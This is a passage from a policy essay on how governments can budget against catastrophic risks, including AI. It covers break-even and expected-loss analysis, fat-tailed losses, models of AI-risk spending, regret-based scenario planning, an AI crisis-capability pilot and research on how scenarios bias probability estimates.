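|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | £1m | £0.005 |
| 0.1% | £10m | £0.05 |
| 1% | £100m | £0.50 |
| 2% | £200m | £1.00 |
| 5% | £500m | £2.50 |

A report that calls the attack plausible without saying how plausible is consistent with every row of the table. One official could cite it to support a £1m budget and another to support a £500m budget, and neither would be misreading it.

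Break-even analysis makes the question easier, because officials only have to agree whether the probability is above or below 2%. Two experts who put it at 3% and 10% would both approve the programme. If the probability is only said to lie between 0.01% and 5%, the answer depends on how people spread their belief across that range, and two people who both say they have no idea might reach different answers. Someone who thinks every value equally likely has an average of 2.5% and should approve the programme. Someone who thinks the probability is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1% has an average of about 0.8% and should reject it.

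### What the money achieves

Scenario writers usually explain how a harm comes about and say much less about how far spending would reduce it. An error in *r* matters as much as an error in *p*. If the grid programme removes half the risk, it is justified at an annual attack probability of 0.4%, but if it removes only a hundredth, the probability has to be 20%.

The first £200m will also tend to do more good than the next. If no amount of money could remove more than half of the risk, and each £200m removed a fifth of the removable risk that was left, the first £200m would remove 10% of the original risk, the second 8% and the third 6.4%. At an annual probability of 3%, these reductions would be worth £300m, £240m and £192m. A ministry that checked only the total would overspend, because all three together would prevent £732m of losses for £600m even though the third would cost more than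 it saved.

With these returns, whether to spend and how much both depend on the annual probability. The best budget is zero at 1%, about £100m at 2%, £460m at 3% and £920m at 5%.

A single scenario also leaves out losses of other sizes. In the earlier lognormal example, the 1-in-100 loss was £105bn. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives £1.05bn a year, but the average loss across all years is £7.4bn. A measure that works equally well against losses of every size is therefore worth about seven times the value calculated from the scenario alone, while one that blocks only the exact attack in the scenario could be worth almost nothing.

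Preventing smaller losses can sometimes be enough to justify a programme. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the example of American pandemic defences. Using an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16tn, they calculate that cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32bn a year, more than the defences they propose would cost. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the defences would need to prevent one in five of them to achieve that. Any protection against a worse pandemic is an extra benefit, so people can support the spending without agreeing on how likely an unprecedented one is. A cyber-defence programme that also stopped ordinary ransomware might be justified on similar grounds.

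Even a programme that prevents more in losses than it costs may not be the best use of the money. If £200m would prevent either £300m of losses from AI or £600m of losses from floods, a ministry that can afford only one programme should choose flood prevention.

### When the tail takes over

In the expected-loss formula, a £100bn loss is 100 times as bad as a £1bn loss. This understates the harm of a disaster that takes away most of what people live on, because a pound matters more to people who have fewer of them. Economists often assume that an extra pound becomes four times as valuable if consumption halves, and 10,000 times as valuable if consumption falls to 1% of today's level.

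*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how very unlikely catastrophes can dominate a cost-benefit calculation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe, after which consumption could settle anywhere between today's level and some floor, with every level equally likely. If the floor is 1% of today's consumption, people would give up £1.99 today for a guaranteed extra £1 in that uncertain future, ignoring interest. If the floor is 0.1%, they would give up £10.99, and with no floor there is no limit to the amount. Nearly all of the £9 difference comes from outcomes with a combined probability of about 1 in 11,000.

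The example assumes an unusually extreme distribution, but Weitzman argued that ordinary statistics can produce one with the same property. If future growth follows a bell curve whose spread is known, extreme falls are so rare that the answer stays finite. But people usually estimate the spread from limited data, and allowing for that uncertainty makes the tails fatter. With ten observations, an outcome at least five standard deviations below average has a probability of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under the bell curve.

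As the falls get larger, their probability now shrinks like a power of their size, while the value of an extra pound grows exponentially. For large enough falls, the value grows faster than the probability shrinks, however many observations there are. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

To keep the answer finite, Weitzman added a floor on consumption, below which people die, and tied its level to the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If a life is worth 100 years of consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 years, the floor is about 0.1%. Weitzman thought the value for civilisation as a whole was presumably much larger than for one person, but he could not say how large, and he pointed out that the analysis then depends on a number nobody knows.

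The theorem holds only if the value of an extra pound grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Analysts must also have no firm knowledge, such as from physics, that rules out the largest losses. And they must not start by assigning too little probability to very large values of the unknown spread.

Weitzman thought analysts had to judge case by case whether the theorem mattered, and he admitted he did not know how much extra caution it justified. He did not conclude that governments should spend without limit. He put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%, but called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". His list of other possible catastrophes included "runaway computer systems", though his intuition was that climate change was more worrying.

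*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a discussion draft by William Nordhaus (2010), offers a way to tell when extreme, unlikely events dominate a policy decision. A building code might ban construction within 100 metres of a geological fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance. Regulators could then recalculate the distance to include the 1-in-1,000-year earthquake, the 1-in-10,000-year earthquake and so on. If the distance settles down, cost-benefit analysis still works, although rare earthquakes may matter a great deal. Weitzman's theorem describes the case where the distance keeps growing without ever settling.

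Nordhaus thought that case required very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it will hit, and nobody behaves that way. He also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If nothing can stop the worst asteroids, *r* in the notation of the grid example is zero, so those asteroids have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence, however large *L* is.

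He then looked for evidence that the tail was fat enough. He estimated from ice-core records covering 400,000 years that each doubling of carbon dioxide would cause at most around 12°C of warming. He also examined the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of cases, mostly because of wars and commodity shocks. With a tail of that shape, the result would become infinite only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumed. This is only modestly reassuring about a global catastrophe, because those countries collapsed while the rest of the world kept trading and sending aid.

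*The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when benefit-cost analysis applies. In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Their disagreement is therefore smaller than the word "infinite" suggests. Quiggin (2017) supports a position between theirs, finding that most of the estimated social cost of carbon dioxide comes from the upper tail of climate sensitivity, even without fat tails, unlimited losses or events with a probability of 1% or less.

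There isn't even the kind of evidence for AI that Nordhaus used to limit the estimated probability of extreme climate outcomes. Weitzman's argument is therefore a good reason not to drop extreme AI outcomes from an analysis just because their probabilities are small and uncertain. But it doesn't show which measures a ministry could use to reduce the risk.

### A model of spending on AI risk

Charles Jones (2025) put numbers on all of these quantities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In his model, a typical American divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, either AI kills everyone or the danger passes. Each extra dollar spent on safety lowers the chance of extinction by less than the one before, and the best budget is reached when the added safety is no longer worth the lost consumption.

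Four assumptions do most of the work in the baseline case:

- With no spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, once, at the end of the decade.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending the equivalent of one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10m, in line with American government practice, or about 180 times average annual consumption.

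Jones gives no value to future generations. His baseline answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
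| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5m | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Better technology for reducing risk can raise the budget by making spending more worthwhile, or lower it because a smaller sum is enough. The recommended share can also drop to zero, as in Jones's example of an initial risk of 0.1%.

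Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other main inputs. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no recommended spending fell to 12.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so the 65% figure is not the probability that 1% of GDP is the right minimum.

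The recommended shares are also hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person nearly 1.6 years of income, or about $88,000 at his figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. This lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10m a life. The model appears to include the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

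Charging for all ten years has the same effect in the model as making the risk ten times smaller. The recommended share is then 15.8% for a 10% risk of extinction, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for a 1% risk. Jones mentions a survey in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The corrected model still produces a very large budget under those estimates, but not under Jones's more cautious baseline.

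A more basic objection applies to the 1% itself. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that work like Jones's assumes that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining whether it would have reasons to. If such an AI might not harm people, extinction is less likely than losing control.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that even with a risk of about 1%, a benevolent planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction. They assume the payment removes the danger completely, so their result is the most that safety could be worth. They infer a colossal underinvestment in AI safety, which may well be true, but both that inference and a budget need evidence of how much further spending would reduce the risk.

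### Starting from a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of these difficulties by starting with things a government could buy. Their list for the United States includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400bn over a decade, with at most $10bn of that going to AI safety and governance.

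They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives a 17% risk over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade if the risk is constant. They then assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This means the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one out of 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence.

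Shulman and Thornley value this with figures that American agencies already use. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7m a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27tn. They assume the government pays the full cost upfront and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a 7% annual discount rate, the benefit is worth $646bn today, well above the cost.

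The benefit is more than 20 times the cost, using the paper's estimate of the likely reduction in risk (0.5 percentage points), a central value of $11.8m per life and a 3% discount rate. These calculations exclude benefits to foreigners and the value of future generations. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people alive today.

On the cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the ten-year risk by 0.062 percentage points. That is about 3% of a 1.85% risk, which sounds achievable. If the true risk were ten times lower, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even, which sounds much harder. The paper describes its AI estimates as the most speculative, and it offers the claim about one world in 1,000 as a plausible judgement without fully defending it.

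The AI part costs so little that a much smaller chance of success would justify it. A $10bn programme would break even if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe over the decade. On Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, though, $10bn would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in 800,000. The case for the programme therefore depends on early, well-chosen projects reducing risk by far more per dollar than his average, which is quite likely when a field is small. But this case does little to show whether it would be worth spending 1% of GDP, which for the United States would be about $280bn a year.

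Shulman and Thornley also think ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to reduce extinction risk nearly as much as the policy some people want, which gives overwhelming weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. That policy would justify almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in the risk, and they think voters would reject it.

### Irreversible losses

Some people argue that a government should act before it has a reliable probability if the loss would be permanent. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended a version of this precautionary argument for irreversible and catastrophic harms. Unlike an extinction, an unnecessary delay can be corrected later, and it also gives the government time to learn.

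Suppose a government can approve a new technology now or wait a year. The technology has a 95% chance of bringing £10bn in benefits and a 5% chance of causing a permanent net loss of £140bn. Approving it now is worth £2.5bn on average (0.95 × £10bn − 0.05 × £140bn), so a government that had to choose between now and never should go ahead. But if waiting costs £1bn of the benefits and reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth £8.55bn (0.95 × £9bn). If officials could instead notice the harm early and stop it after a loss of £5bn, approving the technology now would be worth £9.25bn (0.95 × £10bn − 0.05 × £5bn), which is more than waiting is worth.

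Even when harm would be permanent, the decision still depends on its probability. If the government must choose between approving now and never approving, it should refuse once the chance of permanent harm exceeds 6.7%. If it can wait and learn more, it should delay approval once that chance exceeds 0.7%. Irreversibility therefore justifies caution at a much lower probability. If officials would learn nothing from waiting a year, the argument for delay largely disappears.

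The main objection is that nearly every course of action has an irreversible worst case, including the cautious ones. A country that delays a medical technology may lose people the technology would have saved, and those deaths are irreversible too. Weitzman called his theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and asked whether it would stop all progress if people took it too literally. He also asked how the tail risk of climate change compares with the tail risks of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

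Economists have made arguments both for delaying AI and for moving ahead with it. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. He also cites his own earlier finding that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduced mortality, and work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth might shorten the period of danger. Policymakers cannot choose between these positions just by trying to avoid the worst case, because each side can describe a terrible outcome of the other's policy. Vivid descriptions make the choice harder, since people often pay little attention to how likely a frightening outcome is.

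Precautionary measures work best when they are cheap, give time to learn and create no comparable danger of their own. Those conditions are easier to check than the probability of extinction, but judging whether a delay is worth its cost still requires a rough estimate of that probability.

### What official appraisal guidance says

British officials assess spending proposals using HM Treasury's guidance, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which says that the effort put into a proposal should match its scale, cost, complexity and risk. A £200m programme to guard against a £100bn loss would therefore deserve a fairly thorough analysis even if the loss is unlikely.

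The current edition also warns against relying on a single number. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, decision makers should consider risk and uncertainty, effects without a monetary value, and who gains or loses, alongside monetised costs and benefits. A minister could therefore fund a measure against a rare catastrophe even if its benefit-cost ratio looked poor. This flexibility helps when estimates are weak, but it also lets a minister give a lot of weight to a scenario that nobody has shown to be likely.

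British appraisal also accounts for catastrophe in the discount rate, the rate at which future benefits lose value. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0% for catastrophic risk in this rate, because a disaster may wipe out a project's benefits before anyone enjoys them. The 1.0% covers disruptions unconnected to the project, such as natural disasters, and includes a small allowance for benefits tending to rise and fall with national income. Over 30 years, this component alone reduces the present value of a benefit by about a quarter.

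That is reasonable for most projects. For a programme that prevents catastrophes, however, a general allowance for disaster lowers the value of future protection, while the benefit of preventing a particular disaster has to come from a separate estimate of *p*, *L* and *r*. After complaints about its approach to discounting in the 2025 review, the Treasury commissioned an independent review, and *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) reports the findings.

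American agencies value small reductions in the risk of death, usually by studying how much extra pay people require for dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley report that these studies often concern changes in annual risk of around 1 in 10,000. Applying the same value to a 1% risk that everyone faces at once is a large extrapolation, and it may not hold because people cannot pay more than they have.

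The discount rate can matter just as much. Shulman and Thornley report that the Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3% a year, while the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%. At 2%, preventing a $1tn loss ten years from now is worth $820bn today. At 7%, it is worth $508bn. If the loss is 50 years away, the figures are $372bn and $34bn. Two analysts who agree on the probability, the loss and the effect of the programme can therefore reach budgets that differ more than tenfold.

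## Planning without agreed probabilities

Break-even analysis can settle a decision while experts disagree about a probability, if all their estimates fall on the same side of the threshold, but often they do not. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, and they may also disagree about how the world works. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate paper, applies the term to disputes over the model itself as well as its inputs. Disputes about AI are often of this kind, because people who disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development do not share a model in which to enter their estimates.

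Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. Suppose a ministry is comparing three responses to an AI risk across three possible futures. The table gives total costs in billions of pounds, including the price of the programme and any losses it fails to prevent.

| | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
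| Modest programme | 2 | 17 | 57 | 57 |
| Large programme | 10 | 22 | 50 | 50 |

### Worst cost and worst regret

A ministry that follows the maximin rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the large programme, which never costs more than £50bn. Compared with the modest programme, it costs £8bn more in the mild future and £5bn more in the severe one, but £7bn less in the extreme one. A ministry trying to minimise its average cost would choose the large programme over the modest one only if it thought the extreme future was at least 42% likely.

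*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, says maximin decisions are often too conservative. They can also be perverse, because a disaster that no option can prevent may determine the choice. Suppose the ministry adds a future in which AI does £1,000bn of damage whatever anyone does. Total costs in that future are £1,000bn with no action, £1,002bn with the modest programme and £1,010bn with the large one, so maximin now recommends doing nothing.

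Minimax regret avoids this problem. The regret of an option in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that future. The ministry chooses the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest. In the hopeless future the regrets are only £0, £2bn and £10bn, so that future does not affect the choice.

A preventable catastrophe is different. Suppose it would cost £1,000bn with no action, £900bn with the modest programme and £500bn with the large one. These are the regrets, again in billions of pounds:

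| | Mild | Severe | Extreme | Catastrophic | Highest in first three | Highest in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 13 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Modest programme | 2 | 0 | 7 | 400 | 7 | 400 |
| Large programme | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret favours the modest programme with three futures and the large one with four. A much less severe fourth future would also have changed the answer, provided the large programme would then save more than £10bn compared with the modest one.

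If the first three futures are equally likely, the large programme has the lower average cost once the catastrophe's probability passes about 0.5%. Minimax regret gives the same recommendation whether that probability is 10% or one in a billion. The official who decides whether to include the catastrophe in the table therefore determines which programme is chosen, without anyone having to state or defend a probability.

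Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, shows that the ranking of two options can also depend on a third. If a crash programme that costs £40bn in every future is added to the example with the first three futures, it becomes the cheapest response to the extreme future. This raises the modest programme's highest regret to £17bn, while the large programme's stays at £10bn, so the ministry switches to the large programme. The ministry would not choose the crash programme, whose highest regret is £40bn, but considering it changes the decision. When options are compared by average cost, adding another never changes the ranking of the existing ones.

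### Regret in the electricity market

British electricity planners use minimax regret, which they call "least worst regret", to recommend how much generating capacity to pay for several years ahead. Zachary examined the recommendation for the winter of 2019–20. National Grid, which ran the system at the time, used 19 scenarios. It priced capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year and unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour in each scenario, then compared the regrets. Zachary's version of the calculation gives 47.8 gigawatts, almost exactly what National Grid recommended.

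Two scenarios determined that figure, one with low demand and the other with a cold winter. Both were minor variants of National Grid's main scenarios. The other 17 could have been quite different without changing the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Zachary proved that this happens whenever the decision is a single quantity and the cost curves are convex, bending upwards like a bowl.

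Zachary also worked out which probabilities would have led to the same decision. If only those two scenarios were possible, with a 68% chance of low demand and a 32% chance of the cold winter, a planner minimising average cost would buy 47.8 gigawatts. Giving all 19 scenarios equal weight leads to 48.0 gigawatts, so the choice of rule made little difference in this case. He attributes this to fairly evenly spaced scenarios and similarly shaped regret curves.

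AI scenarios are unlikely to be so evenly spaced. Zachary's mathematics covers a general case in which spending *x* costs *cx* and leaves an expected loss of *b*e^(−λ*x*). Here *b* is the loss with no spending, *c* is the cost of each unit of protection, and λ measures how quickly protection reduces the loss. If *b*₁ belongs to the mildest scenario and *b*ₙ to the worst, minimax regret leads to the same spending as an average unprotected loss of

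(*b*ₙ − *b*₁) / (ln *b*ₙ − ln *b*₁).

If those two scenarios are the only possibilities, the formula implies a 21% probability for the worst one when its loss is 100 times that of the mildest. The probability falls to 11% at 10,000 times and to 7% at a million times. So if a scenario writer makes the worst case vastly worse, a planner who follows the rule will spend as though it had become only somewhat less likely.

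*The Scenario Culture* (2019) criticises least worst regret more bluntly, calling the evidence for it weak and objecting to what looks like a deliberate attempt to avoid assigning probabilities to scenarios. It argues that sparing decision makers discomfort is a poor basis for a decision.

The planners have had to correct for changes in their scenario set. The system operator, now called NESO, has moved more of the uncertainty into probabilistic simulations and puts fewer scenarios into the regret calculation. In 2025 it began adding an ad hoc risk premium to the result. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025, 2026), which reviews NESO's work, supported the premium in both years, and explained in 2026 that it keeps the recommended level of reliability consistent with the previous year's. Ministers do not have to follow the calculation. The energy department, DESNZ (2026), set a target of 39.4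 gigawatts for 2029–30 after considering NESO's recommended adjustments and "wider factors".

### Minimum standards and plans that can change

A ministry can also set a minimum standard and look for options that meet it in every future, or in as many as possible. If it accepts a total cost of up to £60bn, both programmes pass in the first three futures and it can choose the one with the lower price. If the ceiling is £55bn, only the large programme passes. The decision then depends on the ceiling much as it would otherwise depend on probabilities, but voters can at least see the ceiling and argue about it.

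No option meets either ceiling in the catastrophic future. The ministry could raise the ceiling or drop the future from its list, but it would do better to look for another option. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out in 2003, is a method for that search. Analysts start with a proposed plan, test it against many futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan and test it again. They also agree on signposts, which are observable signs that one of those conditions is approaching and the plan needs another look.

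The futures often come from computer models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* samples several models of climate and the economy without giving each a probability. It also describes an earlier study that produced nine futures from a single model by combining three values for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide with three for how much damage warming does.

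The ministry can apply the same cycle to its table. If costs rise in a straight line between the severe and extreme futures, the modest programme becomes more expensive than the large one once the loss without any action exceeds about £59bn. The modest programme fails above that level, so the ministry should look for early signs of such losses.

It could then try a staged plan, in which it starts the modest programme and spends another £1bn preparing to expand it. If the warning comes in time, the total cost is £3bn in the mild future, £18bn in the severe one and £51bn in the extreme one. The highest regret is £3bn, less than half that of either original programme. If the warning comes too late to expand, the extreme future costs £58bn and the highest regret is £8bn, slightly more than with the modest programme alone. The staged plan is attractive because it doesn't require a forecast of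 which future will arrive, but the signpost must appear early enough to expand the programme.

### The fifteen American scenarios

All these methods depend on which futures the planners test. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what emergency services should be able to do. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including attacks with a nuclear device, anthrax and nerve gas. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

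GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that officials chose the scenarios in *National Planning Scenarios* for their consequences rather than their probabilities, because terrorism was so uncertain. They left out emergencies for which they thought the country already had well-tested responses, including floods, its most frequent natural disaster. *National Planning Scenarios* says that the aim was a minimum number of credible scenarios and that other hazards were "inevitably omitted". Some state and local officials questioned whether the scenarios were plausible and why so many involved terrorism. Federal officials replied that they had never meant to rank the scenarios by risk.

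The Department of Homeland Security derived more than 1,600 tasks from the 15 scenarios, reduced them to about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into 36 capabilities. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dominance of terrorism skewed the list at the expense of other threats.

GAO's count suggests that the skew was limited. It found that 30 of the 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue, served natural and accidental disasters as well as attacks. Most of the difference was in prevention, because intelligence work can stop a terrorist but not a hurricane. Grant money heavily favoured preparing for terrorism, but legislation and presidential directives had called for that emphasis. Still, GAO could only count the capabilities on the list, not those that planners would have added if they had started with more floods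 and industrial accidents.

Later American planners considered a wider range of threats. For a 2019 national assessment, the emergency agency FEMA (2020) started with 59 threats and hazards, then consulted experts and selected nine natural and human-caused scenarios that would most challenge the country's capabilities.

### A pilot for AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues wanted to apply this kind of planning to AI without carrying over the bias. In a pilot published in August 2026 by a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, they examined what a government would need to be able to do across a wide range of AI crises. The pilot covers four types of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

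For each class, the team chose three questions with two possible answers, giving eight combinations. For cyberattacks, it asked whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts without human approval. For loss of control, one question was whether AI has begun to improve itself. The team then looked for a published scenario to fit each combination, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. When several scenarios fitted, it generally took the most severe. The four classes have 32 combinations, but the library has only 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures), so a few combinations are empty.

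It defined each capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed AI system, and listed 65 of them. Raters first answered three yes-or-no questions, or gates: whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales.

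A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets a chosen rule. The team tried five.

| Rule | What a capability must do to count in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at a cost only in money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
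| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing rule in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

(Despite its name, the no-regret rule is not minimax regret. It counts the futures in which a capability is useful and never compares the costs of different choices.)

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this result holds up, a government could start building those capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept.

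The exception was the decisive-only rule, which mobilising institutions met in only 4% of scenarios. Containing deployed AI systems met it in 32%, the highest share for any capability. Capabilities that help in many crises may therefore differ from those that can stop one, and a government worried mainly about extreme outcomes would care most about the second group. In the pilot, the capabilities needed only in existential scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

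The agreement between the other rules is not very surprising, because they all use the same ratings and require a capability to be at least partly effective. A capability that raters considered useful in many scenarios will therefore tend to score well under any of them.

The pilot is also small. The team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and calls its specific ranking tentative. Rating every capability once against each of 28 scenarios would take 1,820 assessments, each with several parts. The ratings also leave out what a capability costs to build, which a finance ministry would want to know first.

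In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. This finding is tentative, but it would matter a great deal to that ministry if a larger study confirmed it. The earlier spending examples assumed that the first £200m would do the most good. But if a response fails whenever one part is missing, the first few purchases might achieve very little until the government has bought the rest.

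### Forecasts and triggers

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report published in April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They advise planners to look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially ones nobody has prepared for.

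They also recommend tying reassessment to observable developments. For example, governments should revisit plans that assume slow progress if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The evidence needed depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before companies release them, while help for workers can respond to job losses and changes in pay. The administrative systems for delivering that help take years to build, so a government that starts building them only after the job losses will be too late.

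Sarma and colleagues want these triggers to start a review without committing the government to a particular response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. People struggle to specify the right threshold in advance and then dispute what it means once a system crosses it.

That is sensible for a complicated question such as whether AI has changed the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, but it also lets a government hold a review and then do nothing. RAND's crisis games led to a firmer proposal for unemployment, in which spending powers approved beforehand take effect once job losses cross a threshold. An automatic rule seems easier to justify there, because governments already measure unemployment and have long experience of paying benefits.

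### Weights return with the budget

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to begin with investments that are useful in many futures, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. This advice works well while those investments are cheap, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. They also warn that comparing the consequences of too much preparation with those of too little can justify almost any amount of precaution.

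A ministry with a fixed budget has to turn down some useful projects. Convergence Analysis, a research group that advocates scenario planning for AI, concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then judge which scenarios are more likely.

Counting scenarios still involves that judgement. Suppose the ministry can afford one of two capabilities. The first helps in 12 of 28 scenarios and the second in nine, so it buys the first. An analyst then takes one scenario in which only the second capability helps and splits it into five versions that differ in minor details. The second capability now helps in 13 of 32 scenarios and the first in 12, so the ministry reverses its decision although it has learned nothing about the world. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the composition of the library implicitly sets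 the weights. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they preferred severe ones, which is one such implicit weight.

The pilot's three questions per class make these choices easier to inspect, and a critic can propose different ones. But a ministry that ranks capabilities by how many of the grid's eight combinations they cover is treating those combinations as equally likely and equally harmful, which the grid does not establish.

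Explicit probabilities can be useful without being precise. In the ministry's original table of three futures, the modest programme has the lowest average cost for anyone who gives the extreme future a probability between 5% and 41%, however they divide the rest between the mild and severe futures. Experts whose estimates differ eightfold within that range can still recommend the same programme.

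## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement

A rough probability can be enough to choose between programmes, but the person who estimates it has often just read a scenario. Psychologists have studied how scenarios affect people's estimates since the 1970s. In most of their experiments, a vivid or detailed description raised the probability people gave, although it is often hard to tell whether the higher estimate was worse.

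### Adding a cause to an outcome

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations would both happen.

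The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because relations are suspended in every future where both things happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's. Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller effect in the same direction with a question about oil, and with one about floods that they asked 245 students in Canada.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
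|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

(These are geometric means, which suit estimates that differ by factors of ten or more.)

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than to judge the chance that both will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks that, if it happened, it would have a 40% chance of leading to a break in relations. The chance of both is 0.4%, but the forecaster thinks of the 40% first and gives a higher answer as a result.

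An error of this size would matter when setting a budget. In the earlier example of an attack on the electricity grid, a programme that removed a tenth of the risk of a £100bn loss would be worth £14m a year if the annual probability of that loss were 0.14%, and £47m if it were 0.47%.

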